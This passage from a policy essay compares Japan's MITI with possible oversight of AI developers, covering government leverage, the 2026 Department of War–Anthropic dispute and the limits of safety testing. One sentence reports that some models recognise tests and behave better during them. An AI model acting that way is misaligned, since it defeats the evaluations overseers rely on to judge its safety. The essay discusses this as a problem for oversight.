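In 1969, the Tokyo District Court limited those powers. A Japanese group wanted to show industrial equipment at trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai, and some of it was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had agreed not to sell to communist countries. MITI refused an export permit. The court held the refusal illegal because the law let officials block exports only for direct economic reasons, and the risk of American retaliation was an indirect one. The case resembles the Sumitomo dispute less than Miwa and Ramseyer suggest, since MITI was not punishing anyone for ignoring its guidance. But it shows that a company denied a permit could go to court and win, even under a statute this vague.

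MITI's levers may have worked more often than these cases suggest, because companies that gave in before a dispute became public would leave little trace in newspapers or court reports. Even Sumitomo followed the quotas for about four months before it refused. But the cases do suggest that a large company with stockpiles, alternative suppliers and a willingness to sue could bargain with MITI on fairly equal terms.

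### What governments control that AI developers need

Governments do not ration foreign currency to AI developers, but they control other forms of support that developers need. The Cairo Review commentary *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets. Governments could also use threat intelligence and consumer protection investigations as leverage.

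Chip export licences are the closest match to MITI's import quotas. The US Commerce Department decides whether companies may ship advanced AI chips to many countries, so a developer that wants a data centre abroad may depend on its approval. Often, though, the chipmaker or the data centre's owner needs the licence, and in those cases the pressure reaches the developer only indirectly. An American developer also needs no export licence for chips it uses at home, whereas MITI's currency allocations covered materials that manufacturers needed to operate in Japan at all.

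Procurement is quicker to use because a government can usually buy from developers that cooperate, and stop buying from the rest, without a new law. How much pressure this puts on a developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from the state. The pressure may be greater if private customers treat a government contract as a sign that a product is secure, or if they hold government contracts themselves.

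Data centres also need land, grid connections and sometimes their own power plants. A national government can speed up or delay the permits it controls. In the United States, though, states, local governments and utilities control much of what a data centre needs, so a federal AI office would need their help first. Permits also give officials the most leverage before construction, because a developer needs much less from them once the data centre is running.

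Intelligence agencies can give developers classified information about threats, such as a foreign government's attempts to steal a model. Sharing this information works well as a reward for cooperating, but withholding it as a punishment makes little sense, because a developer that has not been warned is more likely to have a dangerous model stolen, and preventing such theft is one of the overseer's aims.

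Consumer protection investigations put pressure on companies by threatening to burden them, not by withholding a benefit. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. Even if no case follows, an investigation takes up money and executives' time. But the commission has these powers to protect consumers. If officials offered to drop an investigation in return for an unrelated safety concession, they would be using their powers in a way that Japan's Administrative Procedure Act now forbids Japanese officials to use licences.

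The tools available to China's government are closer to those MITI had in 1955 than anything available in Washington. A Cairo Review commentary lists cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement, partnerships with state-owned companies, the allocation of computing power and administrative guidance itself. It adds that heavy use of these tools could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs on whom China's developers depend.

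### The Department of War and Anthropic

The best-documented case so far of a government using leverage against an AI developer came in 2026, when the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted Anthropic to let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

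American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. It offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

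On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

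Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. These measures went far beyond cancelling a contract. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Department, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

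Anthropic still did not give in. It sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the conditions of the procurement statute behind it. Her ruling left the Department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means and choose any other AI supplier, but not to punish Anthropic through other companies' contracts.

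The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under a 2018 law on supply chain security. It refused in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found ample support for the view that keeping Claude in the Department's systems posed a risk covered by that law. On free speech, it held that the Department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

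The two courts also described Claude differently. The appeals court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin found that the restrictions on the Department's version were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down once it was deployed. She discussed one case of refused requests, at a public health agency, and traced it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.

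On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complains on behalf of technology companies that government contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

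As in the Sumitomo dispute, officials asked for something the law did not require, then publicly threatened to use a power that existed for another purpose. The company again answered that it would rather go to court. But MITI had backed away and compromised within two months, while the Department carried out its threat and still did not get the contract term it wanted.

The government also needed Anthropic's products, which made the threat harder to sustain. A Department official was still exchanging draft contract language with the company on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Government agencies were soon discussing how to use it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying it. A government that withholds contracts from a leading AI developer may be giving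 up one of the best models available, whereas MITI could have withheld coal from Sumitomo without losing anything it used itself.

### When a developer would comply

We can set out a developer's choice as a simple calculation. Suppose an official asks it to delay a release, and let:

- *C* be the cost of the delay to the developer
- *p* be the chance that the government uses a lever if the developer refuses
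- *S* be the loss to the developer if the government does so
- *R* be the value of the goodwill it earns by complying

A developer that cares only about its expected profit complies if *C* is less than *pS* + *R*.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI office asks a developer to delay releasing a model by 60 days. The delay would cost $400 million, losing access to some government contracts and permits would cost $3 billion, and goodwill is worth $50 million. If rivals can release their own models in the meantime, some customers leave for good and the cost of the delay rises to $900 million.

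| Do rivals also delay? | Cost of delay (*C*) | Chance the lever is used (*p*) | *pS* + *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $400 million | 10% | $350 million | Refuses |
| Yes | $400 million | 20% | $650 million | Complies |
| No | $900 million | 10% | $350 million | Refuses |
| No | $900 million | 20% | $650 million | Refuses |

The developer complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 12 per cent when rivals also delay, or above 28 per cent when they do not. An office that can get every developer to wait can rely on a much less credible threat than one that asks them one at a time. This was part of the appeal of cartels in Japan, and it is why competition law matters so much for any informal request to delay.

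The same calculation helps explain the Japanese refusals. Sumitomo's coal stockpile and access to pig iron made *S* small, and its threat to sue probably lowered *p*. Sanko had no use for state loans, so losing them did it no harm. Goodwill was presumably worth more to companies that expected to need MITI's approval every year, which would help explain why so many of them complied without resisting.

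Anthropic's case fits less neatly. It refused even though it faced a loss of billions of dollars and an explicit deadline, which made both *S* and *p* high. The company said dropping the two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. We could count that as a very large *C*, but officials could not have reliably estimated it beforehand. For a safety request, the same kind of conviction could help the office, because a developer already worried about a model may see little harm in a delay.

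Courts affect *p* too. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that officials will try to use the lever, and a 50 per cent chance that a court will let them. Then *p* is 20 per cent, and the developer complies if its rivals are also delaying. If it later thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that a court will let them, *p* falls to 10 per cent and it refuses, even though the officials are just as determined as before.

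## What MITI's direction achieved, and with which technologies

A company's compliance is of little use if officials ask for the wrong thing. MITI made requests and plans for decades, and scholars disagree about whether it backed the right industries, whether its support made them grow, and even whether it was directing them at all.

### Johnson's causal claim

Johnson argued that state direction explains much of Japan's move into heavy industry and chemicals, and therefore much of its growth. In the 1950s Japan had cheap labour and little capital, which favoured textiles and other light goods. MITI deliberately promoted different industries instead. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, quotes a senior official, Ōjimi Yoshihisa, who said production costs should have made these industries "the most inappropriate for Japan". He listed steel, oil refining, petrochemicals,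 cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and electronics. MITI expected demand for these goods to rise faster than incomes, and productivity in making them to rise quickly.

Johnson's claim holds only if the government favoured these industries over others, its support drew in capital and workers, and the industries grew faster than they would have without that support. For AI oversight, showing that support drew in capital and workers would be enough, because it would mean companies had changed what they did.

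### Support and growth by sector

Researchers used to study Japanese industrial policy mostly through case studies of particular firms or industries, which made it easy to dwell on the successes. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993 working paper, published 1996) instead compared sectors across the economy. *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (Pinkovskiy, 2008) explains their method and repeats most of it for the 1990s.

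Beason and Weinstein looked at cheap loans from the Japan Development Bank, tax relief, subsidies, and protection from imports. They measured how far each sector's treatment differed from the average for the whole economy that year, because a tax cut that every industry receives gives investors no reason to prefer one industry to another.

They then compared this support with productivity growth, which is the part of a sector's growth that extra workers and capital do not explain:

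*productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour + capital's share of income × growth in capital)*

If output grows by 10 per cent while labour and capital each grow by 6 per cent, productivity has grown by 4 per cent. Beason and Weinstein tested whether sectors with more support than average had faster productivity growth one year and five years later. They repeated the test leaving out one sector at a time, in case a single heavily favoured industry accounted for the result.

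They found no evidence that support raised productivity. Support went disproportionately to slow-growing sectors and those with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs less than doubles the output. We would expect the reverse from Johnson's account. According to Pinkovskiy, they also found that support drew labour and capital into the favoured sectors, and that politically influential sectors got most of it.

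In his own data for 1992 to 1998, Pinkovskiy found no reliable link between support and growth either. Electrical machinery had the fastest growth, at 6.4 per cent a year, and relied on state loans slightly less than average. Electricity, gas and water relied on those loans far more than any other sector, and their productivity fell by about 2 per cent a year. Tax relief appeared to help when he left out mining, but the link disappeared when he also left out machinery makers. He suspects an error in the data, because the tax figures combine all machinery makers and may credit the successful ones with relief that went to the struggling ones. By the 1990s, though, MITI had lost most of its old policy tools, so these results are weak evidence about its best years.

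The original study is harder to dismiss, but a government may support an industry because it is already failing. Coal mining could deliver votes but had poor prospects, so it would lower the average growth of supported industries even if all the support for electronics had been well spent. Measuring support over an earlier period than growth only partly solves this, since declining industries usually keep declining.

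The study also measured support from the whole Japanese government. MITI controlled only part of that support, since much of the state lending went to shipping, which another ministry oversaw. None of the four measures captures administrative guidance or the approval of foreign technology contracts. Beason and Weinstein's results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that Japan's subsidies and loans went to the industries of the future, but much weaker evidence about MITI's informal requests, which are the part of the model that an AI office would want to copy.

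### Whether the government tried to direct industry

Miwa and Ramseyer think it makes no sense to debate whether the government succeeded in promoting growth by intervening in industry, because in their view it did not try to. Japanese voters repeatedly elected pro-business conservatives rather than the socialists and communists who promised more state control. Politicians who wanted to stay in office therefore had no reason to give officials the power to direct investment, and officials could not have directed it without that power.

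They trace MITI's reputation to politicians and Marxist scholars. The politicians claimed credit for the boom and passed off ordinary favours to their supporters as a growth strategy. The Marxists, who dominated Japanese social science and believed in planning, accepted these claims, and Western scholars then relied on the Marxists' work.

Part of this fits Beason and Weinstein's results well. If loans and subsidies were mostly political favours, we would expect them to go to influential sectors with slow growth. But the argument from elections is weak. People had many reasons to vote against socialists, and parties that favour business often protect and subsidise it. MITI also tried to direct investment in some industries, such as petrochemicals, where it turned down companies whose proposed plants were too small. Miwa and Ramseyer are more convincing when they show, as with Sumitomo Metals,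 that MITI had trouble getting its way.

### Policies that industry proposed

Historians working from company records and trade journals have found that MITI often adopted plans that companies already had. *From Coal to Petroleum* (Nagai, 2025) studies the chemical industry's change of raw material. Acetaldehyde, an ingredient of synthetic fibres and plastics, used to come from coal. Petroleum-based plants made 40 per cent of Japan's supply in 1964, 70 per cent in 1965 and all of it by 1969.

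The switch to petroleum came soon after MITI made it an official aim in December 1959, but some chemical companies were already making the change. A MITI official had reported this in a trade journal three months before the announcement. The companies had their own reasons to switch, since petroleum was much cheaper than coal as a raw material, and acetaldehyde used up a lot of ethylene, which the new petrochemical plants needed to sell. For ammonia, MITI issued formal expansion plans in 1965 and 1967, but at the industry's request.

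Nagai thinks American scholars gave MITI more credit partly because they relied on earlier studies and interviews, while Japanese scholars made more use of archives. He also cites the historian Kikkawa Takeo, who found that the well-organised electricity industry took the lead in making its own policy, while the poorly organised oil industry accepted more regulation. Frontier AI developers are few and well funded, which may make them more like the electricity companies.

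A policy that industry proposed can still help by settling a dispute between companies or giving them the confidence to invest. But it is poor evidence that officials could have got companies to act against their wishes.

### Policies that missed their aims

When MITI had its own plan for an industry, it usually wanted fewer, larger companies. It first wanted a single state-backed company for each of the aircraft, petrochemical and computer industries. Shimamoto has compared what happened in the three cases.

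In **aircraft**, MITI got what it wanted. In 1959 it set up the Nihon Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation, which was partly state-owned, to design and sell a passenger plane, the YS-11. Six private manufacturers made the parts, and the corporation paid their costs plus a profit, so they had no reason to save money. They also had little reason to ask what airlines wanted, because the corporation controlled the design. The corporation did not open a sales department until six months after the first flight, and the department started with ten employees. By the 1969 financial year the corporation had lost 8.6 billion yen, and it lost another 14.5 billion the following year. The manufacturers said they had only followed instructions and that the government should pay.

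In **petrochemicals**, MITI left production to private companies but tried to limit how many could enter. It set a minimum size for new plants making ethylene, the industry's basic material, and raised it from 40,000 tons a year in 1960 to 300,000 in 1967. The established producers supported the increase because they expected it to deter newcomers. But MITI had to approve anyone who met the standard, and companies that might have built small plants or none now planned very large ones. Three new groups won approval under the 300,000-ton rule, and five existing producers got permission for second sites. Some companies worked around the rules. Tonen Sekiyu Kagaku, for example, built a small plant for the regulated first stage of production and a large one for the later stages, then asked MITI to let it correct the mismatch.

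Optimistic forecasts made this worse, since officials who expected demand to soar had no grounds for rejecting large plants. When the oil crisis came, the industry had far too much capacity, and companies had to agree on which plants to scrap. The threshold was meant to limit construction but had encouraged more of it. That should worry anyone designing size thresholds for AI, although those usually decide which developers face extra duties, so developers would more likely try to stay below them.

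In May 1961, as Japan prepared to open its market to imported cars, MITI proposed dividing **car makers** into three groups. An accompanying bill would have restricted new entrants. According to Honda's company history, two companies would make ordinary passenger cars and two would make special vehicles such as luxury and sports models. Honda's *Launching the S360 and T360* adds that two or three would make very small cars.

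Honda was then a motorcycle company developing a sports car and a small truck. In a 1983 television interview, its founder, Soichiro Honda, recalled telling Sahashi Shigeru, the official who later threatened Sumitomo Metals, that Honda had a right to make cars and that the law could not reserve the business for existing makers. This is one side's memory of an argument twenty years earlier. Parliament never passed the bill. Honda showed its vehicles at the Tokyo motor show in October 1962, entered the market in 1963, and became one of the largest car makers in the world.

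MITI's protection of the car industry was separate from its attempt to reorganise it. *Infant industry argument for trade protection and Japanese automotive industrial policy* reports that the government tightly controlled car imports after the war because it was short of foreign currency. Toyota's *Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital* reports that Japan freed imports of trucks and buses in April 1961 but restricted passenger cars for longer, because Japanese makers could not yet compete on price. Quite possibly, the import limits helped these companies and the plan for three groups would have hurt them.

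**Computers** were the success. MITI proposed a single state-backed company in 1960, but the manufacturers refused and the Ministry of Finance was reluctant to pay. MITI settled for a joint company, set up by seven manufacturers, that bought their computers and rented them to customers, as IBM did with its own. Each manufacturer had to buy back its machines when the rental ended, so it still bore the loss if it made a bad computer. The government also paid three of the manufacturers to develop a large computer together. It never went on sale, but they used what they had learned in competing products. Foreign machines made up 79 per cent of computer deliveries in Japan by value in 1961, but Japanese machines outsold them there from 1968.

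Shimamoto concludes that industries sometimes did best when MITI's plans were not carried out and companies could make their own decisions. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only a few cases, but it fits the car industry too.

### The defenders' reply

Noboru Hatakeyama, a former MITI vice-minister, defended the ministry in an interview with Kato and Nishigaki in *Lessons of Japanese Industrial Policy*, but he credited it with less than Johnson did. He said that from the 1960s private business drove growth, with industrial policy as a complement. He also conceded that MITI had encouraged steel mergers somewhat too much.

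Hatakeyama thought MITI's main achievement was to set a deadline for ending protection. Makers of cars, colour televisions, semiconductors and computers knew that foreign competition was coming, so they used the time to improve. Agriculture had no such deadline, and he thought it should have had one. He also said that politicians seldom interfered with MITI, which is hard to reconcile with Beason and Weinstein's results unless most of the political favours came through other ministries. His own examples are mixed. In 1986, MITI drafted a law limiting who could import petroleum products and wanted it to last five years, but the ruling party extended the term to ten.

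The defenders can also say that nobody knows what would have happened without MITI. Other countries differed from Japan in too many ways to serve as a comparison, and industries that got little help may have needed little. Historians can show that companies already wanted to switch to petroleum, but not how quickly they would have switched without MITI's approval of their plans. Johnson's claim is still unproved, even if this uncertainty means it can't be disproved, and a government thinking of copying MITI needs some positive evidence.

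MITI's bargain with IBM in 1960 may be the best evidence that the ministry's influence depended on having something to offer. IBM held computer patents that Japanese manufacturers needed, and it wanted permission to send its Japanese profits home. MITI gave permission, and in return IBM licensed its basic patents to the manufacturers on equal terms, put off making computers in Japan for two years, and agreed to consult the ministry afterwards. IBM probably would not have given its rivals this head start if MITI had had nothing to offer.

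MITI changed what companies did in some cases, especially where it had something specific to offer them in return. But it remains doubtful that its direction explains Japan's growth.

### The VLSI project

Two research projects show how much MITI's success could depend on the technology. In 1976, MITI brought together the five companies that made Japan's general-purpose computers (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) for a four-year project on how to make very large-scale integration (VLSI) chips, which each hold a very large number of transistors. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) says the purpose was to match IBM's next generation of computers.

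METI puts the total cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. Sigurdson gives a similar figure for the government but says the companies only matched it, which would make the total about 60 billion. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked in a joint laboratory on NEC's premises. The organisers gave it a separate entrance and dining room to avoid favouring NEC.

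The joint laboratory worked on problems that all the companies shared, such as printing finer circuit patterns on silicon and improving the silicon itself. The companies designed and sold their own chips. They also knew roughly what to do, because American companies were ahead of them and sold the equipment. Sigurdson cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the money went on advanced machines from the United States.

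By METI's figures, Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988, and products using the project's results earned more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. Besides the project, Sigurdson credits good quality control and the chipmakers' place within large electrical companies, which could pay for new factories out of their other businesses. Some company insiders thought that only the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment had really benefited, and that the project had neglected software and microprocessors. Japan's lead in memory chips helped it little when the personal computer increased demand for other kinds of chips.

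Even with a clear path to follow, the planners made a large mistake. They expected chipmakers to need electron beams to print circuits in the 1980s, but engineers kept improving the older light-based method. The mistake did little damage because the companies could use the improvements in both cases.

### The Fifth Generation project

By 1982, MITI wanted Japan to lead. Its Fifth Generation Computer Project was an AI project that aimed to build a machine that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described it in a 1983 book review for Reason as an attempt to "break out of the habit of copying". The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* says that MITI chose the name to suggest technology that was pioneering even by international standards.

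MITI set up a central institute, ICOT, and staffed it with researchers from the computer manufacturers and other electronics firms. The project ran for eleven years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives its cost as 54.15 billion yen and says it employed about 100 young engineers. ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. It built special parallel machines to run these programs, the largest with 512 processors.

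The project succeeded by its own measures. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) report in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* that the machines reached the planned speed, about 150 million logical steps per second. According to a summary on a Waseda University page, the project achieved its initial goal, and one theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one.

But hardly anyone used the machines. The applications were only demonstrations, as Feigenbaum and Shrobe note, and the manufacturers lost interest because customers saw little use for the machines and the programming language was outside the mainstream. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, wrote that ICOT had reached its technical goals without showing that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He thought this was partly because the project had developed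 its applications in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have developed them. A June 1992 New York Times article, which Watkins reproduces, did credit the project with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

The AI systems that later became important grew mainly out of neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, rather than logic programming. Few experts anywhere foresaw this in 1982, so it would be unfair to blame MITI in particular. Officials had to choose a direction before anyone knew which one would work. They could measure whether the machine was fast enough, but not whether a fast machine of this kind was worth having.

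Two projects are weak evidence, and using established technology did not guarantee success. The YS-11 was a conventional propeller airliner, and it failed because the companies had little reason to make it well. MITI's research direction seems to have worked best when others had already shown what was possible and the participating companies still had to compete for customers.

### What an AI overseer can know

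An AI office would be in a position more like MITI's in 1982 than in 1976, when MITI could look at an IBM computer and ask Japanese companies for one as good. Officials would have no comparable example to copy, because no country has a long record of keeping highly capable AI systems safe. They could borrow inspection methods from other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, but could not use them to predict how the next model is likely to fail.

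The office would also find it harder to know whether it was succeeding. MITI could read sales and export figures every month. An absence of harm could mean that the office had done its job, that the models were never dangerous, or that nobody had yet tried to misuse them. The office would have to rely mainly on tests, which can mislead because testers look only for the dangers they have thought of. Developers have also found that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Even basic facts about a model can be disputed, as when two courts described Claude differently in Anthropic's cases against the Department of War.

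Unreliable tests are a serious problem. Suppose 5 per cent of new models are dangerous and a test wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones, but the office does not know whether the test catches most of the dangerous models or only a few.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Share of all models that pass | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 4.5% |

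Passing the good test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, while passing the bad one barely changes it. Yet the pass rates differ by only three percentage points. If the office tested 40 models a year, chance alone would often move the pass rate by five points, so the office could use the bad test for years without noticing. It would have to check the test itself, for example by having researchers build models with known dangers and counting how many the test caught. Even that would not show how well the test worked on dangers nobody had thought to build.

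In the Fifth Generation project, ICOT met a precise speed target that turned out to matter little. An AI developer could likewise meet a precise safety target that matters little, and officials might be slower to notice, because a lack of buyers is easier to see than a danger that has not yet caused harm.

Still, an AI overseer does not have to do everything MITI tried to do. It can check or delay a model without knowing which company or line of research will succeed. An official can ask a developer to fix a security flaw without predicting where AI is going, much as a building inspector need not know which shops will do well. Many of MITI's mistakes were forecasts about markets or technology, such as ethylene demand, the number of car makers and the future of logic programming. A safety office could often avoid making such forecasts.

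This seems right for security, record-keeping and accident reporting, where officials can see whether a developer has done what they asked. It is less convincing for the decision to hold back a model, because officials would have to judge how likely the model is to cause harm and whether a delay would help, which are also forecasts. They could be wrong in either direction. For instance, holding back a model that finds software flaws might leave hospitals and power companies exposed for longer. MITI would have made a similar mistake if it had kept Honda out of the car market, and there would have been no Honda cars to show that it was wrong.

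One advantage of delay over picking winners is that officials can usually reverse it. A developer can still release a model after a two-month delay, but it cannot recall one that outsiders have copied. This is a reason to accept some unnecessary delays when the possible harm is very large. The office could also make developers show that a model is safe enough before they release it. Officials would then need less foresight, but they would still have to know enough to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

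## Expert officials and their ties to industry

Few people can tell a good safety case from a bad one, and most of them work for the developers. MITI faced a milder version of this problem. Steelmakers and chemical companies understood their own plants better than any official did, so the ministry relied on an unusual career system for able staff and on close contact with companies for a steady flow of information. That contact also helped companies form cartels, and in retailing it let established shops decide whether a competitor could open.

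### How MITI recruited and kept its officials

Future MITI officials had to pass the Higher-level Public Officials Examination, which all the ministries used. Johnson reports that about 53,000 people took it in 1977 and about 1,300 passed. The ministries competed for the best of those who passed, and MITI hired only a few dozen career officials a year, many of them law graduates of the University of Tokyo. The jobs paid modestly but were among the most prestigious in Japan.

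New officials usually changed posts about every two years, moving between bureaus for particular industries and bureaus for trade or general policy. This rotation gave the ministry people who could see beyond one industry, and left a company less time to win over the official in charge of it. But that official had often just arrived and had to learn the technical details from the companies.

Officials who joined in the same year rose through the ranks together. When one became administrative vice-minister, the others in his year resigned by custom, so that he would have no peers working under him. Most officials therefore left by their early fifties. Until then they had good reason to protect their reputations inside the ministry, because the people who decided their next posting had often known them for decades.

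The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, has nothing like MITI's continuity. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The replacement resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and in November the centre still had only an acting head. A MITI vice-minister, by contrast, had usually spent more than 25 years in the ministry. But careers that long may not suit an AI office, because a generalist who joined in 2016 and changed post every two years might never have worked on a large language model.

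### Amakudari

In *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), retiring officials take posts in companies or bodies their ministry dealt with. Officials who retired at 52 needed another job, and the ministry usually found them one. The law made officials wait two years before joining a company closely connected with their recent work, unless the National Personnel Authority gave permission. The rule did not cover public corporations and trade associations, so some officials spent the two years there. In 2007 parliament barred ministries from arranging these jobs.

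Kumagai Yoshifumi worked on several sides of the same disputes. According to *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, MITI lent him to Japan's competition authority, where he held an important post from 1953 to 1958, while the government was weakening the law the authority enforced. He became MITI's vice-minister in 1968. Ten years later he was president of Sumitomo Metals, the company that had defied the ministry over steel quotas.

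Critics see amakudari as a delayed bribe, in which an official favors a company while in office and gets a seat on its board after retiring. Defenders see it as a way to share information between officials and companies that would otherwise misunderstand each other. Research gives some support to both views. Kent Calder argued in *Elites in an Equalizing Role* (1989) that retired officials went disproportionately to companies with weaker links to government, such as those outside Tokyo or the largest business groups. These companies seem to have hired them for contacts and information that their bigger rivals already had.

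The evidence on favours is strongest for banking. In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001), the economists Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu found that regional banks that took retired Ministry of Finance officials onto their boards tended to hold less capital against losses and to build up more bad loans. This suggests that the ministry went easier on banks that employed its former staff, though weak banks also had more reason to want a well-connected director, so their weakness may partly explain the appointments.

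Although the study concerns a different ministry, it is probably more relevant to AI than anything about MITI, because a bank supervisor, like an AI regulator, has to stop companies from taking profitable risks at other people's expense. MITI's officials mostly wanted what the companies wanted, so the hope of a later job in industry was less likely to corrupt their decisions.

### Embedded autonomy

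The sociologist Peter Evans's *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) is the best-known account of how officials can work closely with industry and still act against its wishes, a combination he called "embedded autonomy". It compares Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with states that had done less for their industries, including India, Brazil and Zaire. The officials Evans describes are autonomous because the civil service recruits on merit, offers long careers with predictable rewards, and fosters loyalty to colleagues over outside patrons. They are embedded because they have regular channels for exchanging information with companies and renegotiating policy.

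Officials who have ties to industry but lack independence from it end up serving the companies they deal with, which is regulatory capture. Independent officials without such ties do not know what companies are doing. Evans thought India's senior civil servants were able and well selected, but too distant from private industrialists and too suspicious of them to get much information or cooperation.

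The concept is too easy to apply after the fact. If a ministry did well, we can say its ties were close but not too close. A fairer test is whether officials ever overrode the companies they were close to. The Sumitomo dispute isn't an example of this, because MITI sided with most of the industry.

Evans also noticed that success weakens the arrangement, because companies that the state has helped to grow need it less and start to resist it. Frontier AI developers are already at that stage. Singh and Reuel (2025) write in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI companies are beginning to rival states in political, economic and technical power, although they reject the idea that companies and states are simply opponents. An AI office would have to build ties with companies that could manage without it, which makes the office's independence harder to keep.

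### Councils, trade associations and cartels

MITI regularly dealt with industry through deliberation councils and trade associations. A deliberation council (*shingikai*) is a standing advisory body of officials, executives and experts that settles policy before the ministry issues it. From 1964, MITI's most important one was the Industrial Structure Council, which had committees for particular industries and problems. The ministry chose the members and its staff wrote the papers, so critics complained that the councils lent legitimacy to decisions officials had already made. Even so, a company that had argued over a policy in committee knew what was coming and why, and could tell officials if the ministry's figures were wrong.

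Trade associations handled the everyday contact between MITI and companies. MITI had a division for each industry, which dealt with that industry's association. The association passed MITI's requests to its members and their complaints to MITI. It also collected figures on output, capacity and stocks. Shared figures help an industry avoid building too many plants at once, but competitors also need them to divide a market, because a quota is usually a percentage of a company's past output.

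The case of the cotton spinners shows how little the two uses differed. When yarn prices fell in 1952, MITI recommended that the large mills limit their total output to 150,000 bales a month, and told each mill its maximum. It threatened to cut the raw cotton quota of any mill that produced more. All the mills complied, and the price soon steadied. Given Miwa and Ramseyer's description of the cotton rules, officials may have had little legal discretion to carry out the threat. The mills may have complied regardless, since they gained from higher prices.

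Many cartels had a firmer legal basis. Between 1953 and March 1982, companies formed 265 cartels under exemptions in the Antimonopoly Law and 19,762 under the "bypass statutes", according to *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*. Cartels under the Antimonopoly Law were probably rarer because they needed the competition authority's approval. Under most of the bypass statutes, companies went instead to the minister in charge of their industry, who often only had to consult or notify the competition authority.

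An AI office would want similar information, such as when each developer plans to train its next model and what its safety tests found. Sharing all of this with the group would reveal each developer's release schedule to its competitors. The office could instead collect the information from each developer separately and pass on only what the others need for safety, such as a description of a new attack and how to stop it. That would lose some of the open discussion that made MITI's councils useful.

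### MITI and the Fair Trade Commission

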